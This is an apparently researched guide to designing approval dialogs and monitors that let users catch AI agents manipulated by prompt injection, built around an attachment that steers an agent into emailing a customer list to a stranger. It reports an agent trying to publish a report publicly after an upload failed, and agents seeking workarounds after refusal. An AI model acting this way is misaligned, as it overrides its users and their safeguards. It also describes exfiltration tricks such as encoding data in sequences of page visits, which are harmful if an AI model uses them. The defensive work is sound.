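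OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the same safeguard, Safe Url, more broadly. Safe Url is meant to detect when the agent would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the action or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. It also covers bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches in its Deep Research tool, which most people wouldn't think of as sending data.

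This is a good model for a disclosure dialog, because it appears only when data might leave and can show the data themselves. Showing only the address is much less useful, because addresses are often long and an attacker can encode a phone number so that it looks like a random string. A warning such as "This link contains a customer's phone number" would be clear to anyone, but the software has to recognize the number first.

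The check for public addresses can also miss leaks. An attacker could publish ten ordinary pages, one for each digit, and have the agent open them in the order of the digits in a phone number. Each address would be public and contain no private data, but the sequence of visits would reveal the number. OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data, and says that its check does not make the page's contents trustworthy.

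Programmers face a similar problem when they upload code, because the command `git push` can look the same whether the shared code store receiving the changes is private to the team or open to everyone. Anthropic has therefore added a check to Claude Code's automated review that looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one incident inside the company, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated review blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

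A dialog could use the same check to show "Anyone on the internet will be able to read this", which is easier to judge than the name of a code repository. Access can change later, because the owner of a private repository can make it public and the owner of a folder can add members. The dialog should therefore make clear that it describes current access, as in "Seven people can open this folder now, and its owner can add more."

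These cases suggest that the dialog should describe what a tool call does, regardless of the tool's name. Saving `customers.csv` to a folder that the supplier can open discloses as much as emailing the file to the supplier. If the dialog describes the action as "Save file", the user has no reason to think about recipients.

### A full list or a summary

Few people would read a dialog that showed all six fields in full for every action. One app in the study by Balash and colleagues held 19 permissions, and showing a file of 412 customers in full would take 412 rows. But a short summary can leave out what matters, as in Facebook's "post to Facebook for you."

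A vague summary can also make people worry about the wrong permissions. Of the six most common permissions in the study by Balash and colleagues, participants worried most about "See your personal info, including any personal info you've made publicly available", which was also the one they felt least sure they understood. Over 70% were at most slightly concerned about each of the other five, which included permission to download and delete all of a user's contacts. Some participants assumed that Google had vetted the apps, which may also explain their low concern.

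A common compromise is to present the information in layers. Karegar and colleagues note that European data protection authorities recommend a short notice with the core information and further details available separately. This works for people who want to check a particular customer's entry. But the extra details can't make up for an inadequate short notice, since hardly anyone opened the optional explanations in browser warnings.

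The first layer can be short if it combines similar items and keeps exceptions separate. "Names and phone numbers of 412 customers" replaces 412 rows without hiding anything important. If the file also has a column of notes about customers' health, that summary is dangerously incomplete, and the health notes should come first. For recipients, "six colleagues and one person outside the firm" is likewise more useful than "seven people". If the software can't read an attachment, for example because it is encrypted, the summary should include "Contents not checked".

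Designers can also leave out facts that are the same for every request of the same type. For example, nobody can reliably recall a sent email, but users would soon stop noticing a line saying so if it appeared on every payment reply. The line is worth including when the email contains personal data or goes to someone new. The dialog for the payment reply then needs only "To your supplier, at the usual address. No attachments." For the customer list, the dialog could say, "This would send the names and phone numbers of 412 customers to an address your firm has never written to. You can't take the file back."

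## Combining origin, recipient and effect in one dialog

A user who reads that 412 phone numbers would be emailed to an unknown address learns what would leave the firm and who would get it, but not where the address came from or how the email relates to their request. Adding those facts makes the dialog longer, so a designer needs to know whether people decide better with more facts and whether the arrangement also matters.

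*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment on both questions. It compares three simpler prompts with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a dialog that connects a proposed action to the earlier steps that led to it.

### When every part of a request looks fine

The ledger addresses a problem that a single request can hide. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

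The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the request. Sending `customers.csv` to a stranger is local because the tool call includes both the file and the address. The violation would be cumulative if the agent first copied the phone numbers into `payment-details.csv` and then sent that file to the supplier's usual address.

### Four ways to show the same request

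The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and 20 of them used each design. After two practice rounds, each person judged 12 requests, six harmless and six that violated the user's stated limits, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

| Design | Unsafe approvals | Legitimate approvals | Comprehension | Median time |
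|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The same, plus the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which presented the log's contents in a different arrangement. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's rate was 7.9 points lower than the log's. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it includes zero.

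The ledger group approved 37 fewer of the 120 unsafe requests than people who saw the conventional prompt, but only seven fewer of the 120 harmless ones, so the ledger group wasn't simply refusing everything. But it still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe.

The experiment can't show which fact helped most, because the log added the user's original limits and the history of the task together. A short dialog that just repeated "summary totals only" might have achieved much of the same improvement, but nobody tested one.

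People also took about 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, which costs roughly 28 cents at $60 an hour. If the ledger led them to stop 31 more of every 100 harmful requests, the extra time would be worthwhile once the expected loss per request exceeded about 91 cents. A request that could lose $5,000 reaches that threshold when the chance of harm is about 1 in 5,500. A long dialog therefore makes sense for a customer list going to a stranger, but not for every payment reply.

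### How the ledger works

The ledger follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original instruction word for word.
- Take the tool, file and recipient from the system's own record, and check them again if they change after the user's review.
- State the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one place.
- Link every claim to the recorded events behind it, and show gaps in the record as gaps.

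In the invoice example, the dialog shows "summary totals only" at the top. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment was "built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the approved auditor. The dialog doesn't label this a violation, so the user has to compare the two statements, but no longer has to find the relevant steps in a log.

Ordinary software supplies the origin, recipient and effect shown in the dialog. It records each operation the agent runs, with its arguments and effects, and does not rely on the agent's own description of what it did. If the agent makes a file from several inputs, the software treats the file as possibly containing data from all of them, as information-flow control does.

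Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the likely effect, compares it with the user's limits, and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is too incomplete to tell, "unknown".

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It flagged 95.0% of the local violations and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. On 120 harmless requests, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

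Without the comparison with the user's limits, the monitor caught only 37.5% of cumulative violations, and false alarms rose to 12.5%. In the customer list case, the user said "Answer this email" and set no limits, so the firm would have to supply its own rule, for instance that customer data may go only to staff and the accountant.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions. It stopped every action it classified as a violation or unknown, and successful attacks against one agent fell from 52 in 120 to six. That agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. Results for a second agent were similar, though both agents ran on small models. Blocking worked without anyone having to read a dialog, which is a good reason to block clear violations and keep dialogs for cases that need a person's judgement.

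"Unknown" may be one of those cases. When the researchers removed part of the record, blocking every unknown action cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. They suggest sending such actions to the user instead and stating what evidence is missing. A dialog could say, "We couldn't trace what this file was made from."

People approved seven of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps, both with the ledger and with the log. A single sentence may compress such a chain too much, so the researchers propose showing the steps in a small diagram. For a file that the agent copied twice, the dialog could print `customers.csv → contacts.xlsx → payment-details.csv`. The experiment gave participants only correct statements. With a real monitor, a missed violation would never appear in the dialog, and a wrong statement might persuade people to approve something they would otherwise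 have questioned.

### Clear displays and false confidence

A display can make checking an agent's work easier without making people better at it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw some answers with the agent's full record of steps and screenshots, and others with an improved display that added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links to the evidence.

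| Measure | Full record | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People identified errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

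People who used the ledger did not have this problem. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than that of people who used the log. The ledger had no check marks and did not rely on the agent's account, which may explain the difference, but the tasks were also different.

An earlier study by the same team suggests that dialogs should also leave out summaries of the agent's steps. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the steps, compared with 65% when they saw requirements and assumptions. With the flowchart, they often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so the display may not explain the whole gap. Still, "The agent read the email, opened the attachment and prepared the requested file" sounds sensible, even though it describes the attack on the customer list. If a dialog does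 include a summary of the steps, it should describe the result of the action first.

### What people miss while watching an agent

Overseeing an agent can also narrow what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulative website designs such as pre-ticked boxes and misleading questions. In the study, 22 people each completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, doing eight others. They could let a recording continue or reject what the agent was doing.

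People overseeing the agent avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often than people working alone did, four equally often, and two less often. The agent was partly responsible for the improvement. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation or stopped to ask in all 16 tasks. People also avoided some manipulations without recognising them, because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected.

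Participants were slightly less aware of manipulation when they oversaw the agent. They reported noticing none in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. One participant said that after the agent clicked on a product, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

With the customer list, a user may consider only whether the agent should be allowed to send this email to this address, and overlook a better option that the agent has not proposed, which is to reply to the supplier without the file. Tang and colleagues recommend that confirmations show which options the agent considered. The dialog can go further and offer the reply without the file as a button.

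### The redesigned dialog

The original prompt was "Allow the agent to send an email?" A better version would be:

> **Send your customer list to an unknown address?**
>
> **You asked:** "Answer this email."
>
> **The agent wants to:** Email `customers.csv` to `accounts@example.net`.
>
> **Source of the address:** A document attached to the supplier's email, not you. We can't confirm who wrote it.
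>
> **Data and recipient:** The names and phone numbers of 412 customers would go to an address your firm has never written to.
>
> **Effect:** Whoever uses that address could keep the list or pass it on. You can't take it back.
>
> **[Reply to supplier without the list]  [Send nothing]  [Send customer list]**

No experiment has tested this whole dialog, and the support for its parts is uneven.

| Line | Why it is there | Support |
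|---|---|---|
| Title | Felt and colleagues found that large headings shape how people interpret smaller text | Evidence from phones; the wording is a judgement |
| User's request | It shows that nobody asked for a customer list | Part of the two best designs in the ledger experiment, but not tested alone |
| Exact action | Unsafe approvals were 11.7 points lower with the exact arguments | Direct, from a small experiment |
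| Source of the address | It separates a stranger's idea from the user's | Indirect, from research on email and web addresses |
| Data and recipient | Zhang and colleagues found more concern after people saw sensitive items listed separately | Indirect; people saw the list after choosing |
| Effect | It saves the user from working out the consequences | The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain; mentioning that the email is final is a judgement |
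| Choices | They let the user finish the task safely | Mostly judgement, with some support from interviews and a study of website logins |

The order is also a judgement call. The request comes first because the user already knows it and can compare everything else with it. The effect comes last, as in the ledger, so it is fresh in the user's mind when they reach the buttons.

The dialog deliberately omits the agent's own explanation, because the agent wrote it after reading the malicious document. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends showing the system's reason before the agent's words, since a dangerous command can come with a calm description. Joshi bases this on building one desktop program for running agents and trying ten others, not on a user study. In the redesigned dialog, the agent's explanation could go behind a "Details" link, with the recorded events that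 support each line.

Some of the lines should change with the case. If the user had mistyped the accountant's address, the source line would read "You typed this address", and the main clue to the mistake would be the warning that the firm had never written to that address. If the recipient was well known but the file had an unexpected origin, the source line should describe the file instead.

### Buttons and defaults

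When the buttons are labeled "Allow" and "Deny", the user has to look back at the text to find out what they refer to. "Send customer list" names the result, so someone who reads only the buttons still learns the most important fact. With "Deny", the user also can't tell whether the supplier will get an answer. Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs, which is another reason to avoid the usual labels, though none of these studies compared button labels in an agent's dialog.

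Tang and colleagues' results show how much defaults and confusing wording can matter. Among people working alone, 33.3% avoided a pre-selected setting that was against their interest, and 45.5% avoided a trick question. These percentages are imprecise because about a dozen people or fewer saw each design. An agent's dialog should have no pre-ticked box such as "Remember this choice" and no double negative such as "Don't block this email".

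The safe default is to send nothing. Pressing Enter or Escape, or closing the window, should leave the file where it is, because people who are typing when a dialog opens can dismiss it by accident. The reply button can be the most prominent, but a stray keystroke shouldn't trigger it, since it also sends an email.

An unanswered dialog should not turn into approval either. Joshi compares refusing after a time limit with waiting indefinitely. Refusing lets the agent continue with other work but makes the decision for the user, while waiting can leave a task stuck all night. Joshi's compromise is to wait and send one reminder. Joshi also suggests limiting one-tap approval to requests the system hasn't flagged, and letting users refuse actions, but not approve them, from notifications on a locked phone. The request involving the customer list would then have to wait until the user could see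 the full dialog.

### A third option

If the dialog has only two buttons, a user who wants to answer the supplier must either leak the list or abandon the task. Four of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they wanted to give the agent an alternative, not just accept or reject its suggestion. Morkonda and colleagues' study of website logins also suggests that people use a less revealing option when they have one.

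The safe option for the third button is a different email, a reply about the payment to the supplier's usual address. The agent's proposed email is addressed to the stranger, so "Send without attachment" could still confirm to the stranger that someone reads this mailbox. The system should prepare the reply as a separate action, show its text, and run the usual checks on it.

A refusal can also mean several things. Salerno and colleagues advise designers to distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. Someone who clicks "Send nothing" might object to the address, to sharing customer data at all, or to acting on anything the document suggests. If the system records only an instruction not to send this email, the agent may still upload the same file to a shared folder.

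The message the agent receives after a refusal could reduce this risk. Joshi recommends naming who refused and stating that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" invites the agent to try another way. For the customer list, the message could be, "The user refused. No customer data may go to this recipient by any route." Joshi notes that such wording can discourage workarounds but can't prevent them, so the software also has to enforce the refusal. To cover the broader objection, a follow-up option could let the user tell the agent to ignore the document's instructions for the rest of the task.

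### How far "always allow" should reach

The redesigned dialog has no "Always allow" button. A user who approves one unusual disclosure, perhaps because the address belongs to a new accountant, has no reason to approve the next one in advance. The button is more useful for routine requests, where its scope matters a great deal. Joshi describes three widths for a saved permission, which would work like this for email:

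| Scope | What the agent could later send without asking |
|---|---|
| This exact email | The same email again, and nothing else |
| Replies without attachments to this supplier's usual address | Ordinary payment replies |
| Anything through the email tool | The customer list, to anyone |

The first option is safe but saves hardly any prompts, because few emails are identical. The third gives away far more than a user answering a payment query would expect. The second is the most useful, as long as payment commitments still need approval.

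The user should see what a permission covers before saving it. Joshi recommends showing this in a line of text, and treating "Always allow" as "Allow once" on a phone if that line doesn't fit. For the supplier, the line could be "Covers: replies to this address, without attachments, until 31 December."

An end date limits the damage from permissions that people forget. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that lets a user type a request, such as access to July's calendar, and then review the permission the software generates. But overlapping permissions can mislead people. If a user grants access to October's calendar and later to the whole year's, deleting one permission may leave October open because the other still covers it. A "Remove" button should therefore list any access that would remain.

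People need to be able to change their minds about permissions, partly because their trust in an agent changes. Wu and colleagues found that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. But when Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in mid-2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when reopened. After a serious refusal, a dialog could offer to show every permission that still applies to the same data or recipient.

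### Adding effort without adding annoyance

Designers can also slow people down before a risky approval. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue for deliberately adding friction at important moments, because people who approve many requests in a row tend to rely on quick habits. This is a position paper, and experiments on the idea have had mixed results.

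In one method, people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of it failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Extra effort can also burden or distract users. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people reported a higher workload with every design that added friction than with ordinary ChatGPT. One participant said that when text kept disappearing behind a timer or a button, the problem became "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of the task. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier work on one kind of visual highlight, which left people skimming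 when there was too little of it and burdened them when there was too much.

People can escape the burden by turning off an agent's prompts, as some users did in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Designers should therefore add friction only to the risky button, in a dialog that rarely appears. Refusing and replying to the supplier should each take one click.

After the user clicks "Send customer list", the dialog could ask, "Who uses this address, and why do they need the list?" This might work better than making people wait or type out the address, which wouldn't tell them who owns it. An employee who has just hired an accountant can answer in a few words, but someone clicking by habit would realize they have no answer. This idea is untested, and a hurried user could type anything, so the system should never treat the answer as proof that the disclosure is safe.

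### Should the dialog recommend an answer?

Chrome's designers got more people to turn back from unsafe websites by making the safe choice look obvious. An agent's dialog could similarly show "We recommend refusing" or "This looks safe". Whether to include this advice depends on how often it would be right and how it would affect people's own judgement.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied the second question by giving 290 people word puzzles in which they had to decide whether a group of words contained a particular theme. Some participants saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some explored evidence without a recommendation, and others had no help.

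The recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before saying that a theme was present, without making them more accurate overall. This happened even when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as those with no help, but took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation. People who knew more about the task did better at the puzzles, but the recommendations still lowered their standard of evidence.

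The size of the effect may differ for agent dialogs, because a word puzzle has no attacker and no customers to harm, but the pattern is still a reason to keep "This looks safe" out of the dialog. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, and notes that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag. If the monitor missed a violation and the dialog recommended approval, the user would have less reason to look for the mistake.

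"We recommend refusing" fails more safely, but users could soon learn to ignore it if the recommendation is usually wrong. In testing, the ledger's monitor caught 89.2% of violations and raised a false alarm on 4.2% of harmless requests. At those rates, if one request in 1,000 were a violation, only about one alert in 48 would be correct. The test deliberately used harmless requests that resembled attacks, so ordinary work might produce fewer false alarms.

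The ledger left out any verdict, partly to keep the researchers' comparison fair. Yan likewise described each action without recommending approval. Leaving out a verdict seems best for most requests. Users can check "Your request didn't mention a customer list" against their own memory, but they would have to trust "High risk" without seeing how it was calculated. Explanations seem to help mainly when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task.

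A dialog can't be completely neutral, since a prominent reply button and a default of sending nothing both favour caution. That is reasonable for a rare request with a serious and permanent effect, where a mistaken refusal means one more click for the user. The dialog should go further only when it can name a rule that the action would break. If the firm forbids sending customer data to unknown addresses, the system should block the email and show this message: "Your firm doesn't allow this. You can still reply to the supplier without the list."

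## Making sure the dialog matches the action that runs

The redesigned dialog protects the 412 customers only if the email that leaves the firm is the one the dialog described. The description must be accurate when the user reads it, and the action must not change between then and when it runs.

Researchers have shown that dialogs built from an agent's own description, or from text on a web page, can mislead users about what they are approving. Ordinary faults can also make the action differ from what the dialog showed. Suppose the user approves an email to one address, the mail server returns an error, and the agent tries again with a second address in the CC field. If the system records only that the user allowed "an email", it will send the new message even though the user never approved the second address.

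### What you see is what you sign

Cryptographers faced this problem with digital signatures, which prove that the holder of a secret key signed a particular file. People decide whether to sign by looking at a screen, but a compromised computer can display one file and sign another. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. *Requirements for Qualified Electronic Signature Creation Devices*, an annex to the European rules on electronic signatures, forbids signing devices from altering the data or preventing the signer from seeing it before signing.

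"What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is impossible to satisfy literally. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. Similarly, a user approving a tool call reads a sentence, but the computer runs the call with a set of arguments, so the user has to trust the software that translated one into the other.

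One solution is a trusted display, a screen that only trusted software can write to. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, have one built in. Ledger's *Clear-signing* describes how a secure chip in the device reads the transaction, the device's screen displays a summary, and the device then signs the original data. Malicious software on the user's computer can send the wallet a bad transaction, but it can't change what the wallet's screen displays.

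The wallet still needs a description of what the data mean. If nobody has supplied one for a type of transaction, the device falls back to what Ledger calls blind signing, in which people approve code they can't read. In May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) encouraged application developers to write accurate descriptions of their transactions and outside security experts to vouch for them. A trusted display can guarantee that nobody altered the summary on its way to the screen, but not that the underlying description is accurate.

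People can also overlook a wrong detail even when the display shows it accurately. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports an experiment on a method in which banks text customers the details of each payment and a code to approve it. Malicious software on the computer can't reach the phone's display. Even so, 21% of users failed to notice that half the digits of the account number had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the altered payments went through.

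Alzomai and colleagues therefore proposed that the phone should compare the numbers, using a photograph of the computer's screen. The phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts, which was too unreliable for everyday banking, but the principle of having a device make the comparison is sound. That principle also supports having an agent's dialog state whether the firm has written to an address before, so that the user doesn't have to compare two addresses by eye.

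### Tying an approval to one action

European payment law requires banks to link each approval to a specific payment. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that has to apply this requirement to an online payment must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The resulting approval code becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes, and the bank may accept it only once. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering.

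For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the list of payees. Under that wording, the code would stay valid if money were moved from one listed payee to another. An agent that sends ten files to ten people needs a stricter rule that ties each file to its recipient.

An approval for an agent's action needs more fields than an approval for a payment. *SUDP* (2026), a protocol for letting agents use passwords and other secrets, ties each approval to the type of operation, the protected object, any specific limits, the party allowed to use the approval, the recipient, an expiry time and a number of uses. For example, an approval to make a payment would work once, while an approval to read an inbox could work repeatedly until it expires.

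Another method is to freeze the request. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the complete tool call when it asks for approval and later runs the saved copy. The agent can work on something else in the meantime, but it cannot change the call.

Freezing the arguments doesn't freeze everything they refer to. If the saved call contains only the name `customers.csv`, and a colleague adds health notes to the file while the user is at lunch, the approved email will disclose more than the dialog described. The system can prevent this by also saving a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. If the hash differs when the email is about to be sent, the user should see a new dialog.

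Wang and colleagues found that some systems, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the tool rather than to the exact command. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users edit an action's arguments before approving it. If they do, the approval must apply only to the edited version.

### Consent integrity for coding agents

In June 2026, Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, adapted the signing principle to coding agents under the name "consent integrity". The proposal puts a separate program, the mediator, between the agent and the computer, and sets four conditions:

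- The mediator describes each action from the action itself, never from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data would go or what the command would permanently delete.
- The user reads the description and answers it through a channel that the agent can't write to or answer.
- No other action can run under that approval.

The second condition is hard to meet for shell commands such as `python3 setup.py`. Weng's mediator therefore opens any script that a command would run and bases its description on the script's contents. No program can work out the effect of every command, so the mediator has to label the commands it can't work out "uninspectable" instead of treating them as safe.

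Weng built a prototype that analyzes commands, describes them and checks that the approved command is the one about to run. Weng only assumes that every consequential action passes through the mediator and that the agent can't interfere with the approval channel. Ensuring both would require support from the operating system. If an agent could run commands by another route, the user's approvals would give no protection.

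Weng tested the prototype on two public catalogues that other people had compiled, one of ways to misuse ordinary programs and one of everyday commands.

| Commands | Number | Prompted, naming a danger | Prompted as "uninspectable" | Ran without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1,330 | 30.5% | 59.5% | 10.0% |
| Everyday use | 28,798 | about 9% | 87.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype asked for approval of everyday commands more often (95.9%) than of the misuse, so a prompt from this mediator gives the user no reason to suspect a command. A prompt that names a danger does give a reason. Some everyday commands deserved a prompt because they delete files or need special privileges, so Weng treats the 87.0% as the better measure of unnecessary prompts. Programmers might see fewer unnecessary prompts in practice, because rare commands count as much in the catalogue as those they use every hour.

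Most of the unnecessary prompts appeared because a program wasn't on the mediator's list of trusted programs. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but allow more misuse, since every misuse the mediator missed ran through a trusted program. Weng concludes that a mediator of this kind can choose a point on this trade-off but can't avoid it.

The proposal guarantees that the description is accurate but not that users will understand it, and Weng did no user testing. The prototype missed none of the malicious commands in a smaller set that Weng wrote. Weng recommends relying on the 10.0% figure instead, because an earlier version also scored perfectly on Weng's own examples but missed common kinds of misuse.

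### The Verifiable Action Card

Browser agents are in some ways an easier case, because a web form has fields for the recipient and the amount. In their Verifiable Action Card, Irshad and colleagues trust the user's typed instruction, the browser's own interface and the code that carries out clicks, but not the web page or anything the model writes.

Just before the agent submits a form, ordinary code reads the form itself to find the recipient, the amount, any file to be uploaded and the website that will receive this data. The code doesn't rely on a button's wording or the model's summary.

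The software then compares the recipient and the amount with the user's instruction to trace where they came from. If the user named neither the outside address nor its domain, the card lists the page as the source of the address and marks the action as high risk. An action is also high risk if the user asked only for information, such as a summary, but the agent is about to submit something.

This text matching is far cruder than provenance labels. In the running example, the user typed only "Answer this email", which doesn't contain the supplier's address, so the software would mark both the harmless payment reply and the email to the stranger as high risk. Irshad and colleagues plan to replace the matching with a method that follows data from the page to the action.

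The card appears in the browser's own interface, which a web page can't draw on or restyle. This software-based trusted display is weaker than a hardware wallet's screen because it runs on the same computer as other software, and the researchers assume that no attacker controls the operating system. The card shows every value as plain text, so text from a page can't change its layout.

"Deny" is the most prominent button and has keyboard focus when the dialog opens. A high-risk action also gets a warning banner, while an action that the user's instruction fully accounts for needs only one tap.

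After the user approves an action, the software checks it again as it leaves the browser. It compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. If either has changed, it stops the action and displays the card again.

A designer who copies this step should include the file in the check. Irshad and colleagues' card displays the name of an upload, but neither the risk rule nor the final check uses it. If the user approved sending an invoice to the accountant and the attachment then changed to `customers.csv`, the email would still pass the check because the recipient was the same.

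### What the evaluation tested

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios (13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks), using web pages on their own computers. The server recorded what each agent submitted, so the scores didn't depend on what the agent reported. The table combines 293 trials with five models.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
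|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt, worded from the page | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

Without a prompt, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only two of the models were tested on the full set of scenarios, and the 100% comes from a model with very few trials. The card hardly affected legitimate work, since the agents failed about a fifth of those tasks even without a prompt.

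The 0% depends on how the researchers simulated the user. When shown the card, their program refused any action the software had marked as high risk and approved the rest, without considering the recipient or the amount. Blocking every high-risk action automatically, with no card, would have given the same result. The experiment is therefore a good test of the risk rule and the final check, but it doesn't test whether the card helps anyone decide.

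The comparison with the ordinary prompt has a similar flaw. The simulated user shown that prompt refused only if it contained one of five words, such as "delete", that weren't in the request. This user had to judge from a label, while the one shown the card received a verdict and obeyed it. The two therefore differed in more than the evidence they received, although Irshad and colleagues describe that as the only difference. The gap between 72% and 0% doesn't measure how much better people would do with the card.

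The card also blocked no legitimate tasks, but the researchers had designed those tasks so that a correct system would let them through. Whenever one involved an outside recipient or an amount, the user's instruction supplied it, so the payment reply to the supplier would not have been among these tasks.

Real users might approve requests despite the warning. With the card in place, agents still reached the harmful step in 76% of the attack trials. If people refused 13.6% of those requests, as Anthropic's testers did, up to about 66% of the attacks would succeed, which is close to the figure for the ordinary prompt. A banner and a prominent "Deny" button would probably lead more people to refuse, but only a study with human participants can measure how many more. The study would have to run long enough for participants to get used to the card, because it appeared about once per legitimate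 task.

The final check doesn't depend on an attentive user in the same way. In the scenario where the recipient changed after approval, the ordinary prompt let the email or payment through, but the card's software stopped it. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that neither the card nor the check covers leaks when an agent merely opens a web address.

### A checklist for reviewers

Someone reviewing an agent's dialog can start by listing each field, where the software gets it and who can influence it. For the customer list, the answers should look like this:

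| Displayed field | Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Saved text of the user's message | The user |
| Recipient | Final tool call, including copied recipients | The agent, and anyone whose text it has read |
| File and number of customers | The file itself | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Source of the address | Provenance record | The tracking software, but an outsider may have named the document |
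| Past contact with the address | The firm's sent mail | Staff, and agents that send mail for them |
| Title, labels and buttons | Text and rules built into the product | The designer |

The dialog can show a value supplied by an outsider, such as a stranger's address, because the user has to judge that value. Outsiders must not supply the words that explain it. If the title or a button repeats text from the agent or a document, the reviewer should have that text replaced. The reviewer should also check tool names and descriptions, because each tool's developer writes them and they may not match what the tool does.

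Ledger's *Signing transactions and messages* calls for "complete and easy-to-understand" parameters. To check for truncation, the reviewer should try the longest address, the longest file name and the largest number of recipients that the system accepts, on the smallest screen it supports. Email addresses need particular care, because cutting off the end removes the domain. If something doesn't fit, the dialog should show how much is missing and keep the approval button disabled until the user has opened the rest.

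The document-signing method in *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) works directly only with plain characters, because anything more elaborate needs its own strict layout rules. An agent's dialog should likewise show every value it didn't create as plain characters. The reviewer can test this by putting a link, a line break and bold text into a file name and checking that the dialog prints them as ordinary characters or visible symbols.

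To test whether the system catches changes after approval, the reviewer should approve a test email and then change one thing at a time before it is sent: the address, the copied recipients, the message, the attachment's name, the attachment's contents and the account that sends it. Each change should stop the email and bring the dialog back. Sending the unchanged email a second time should also require a new approval, unless the user has explicitly allowed repeats.

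## Testing whether a dialog works

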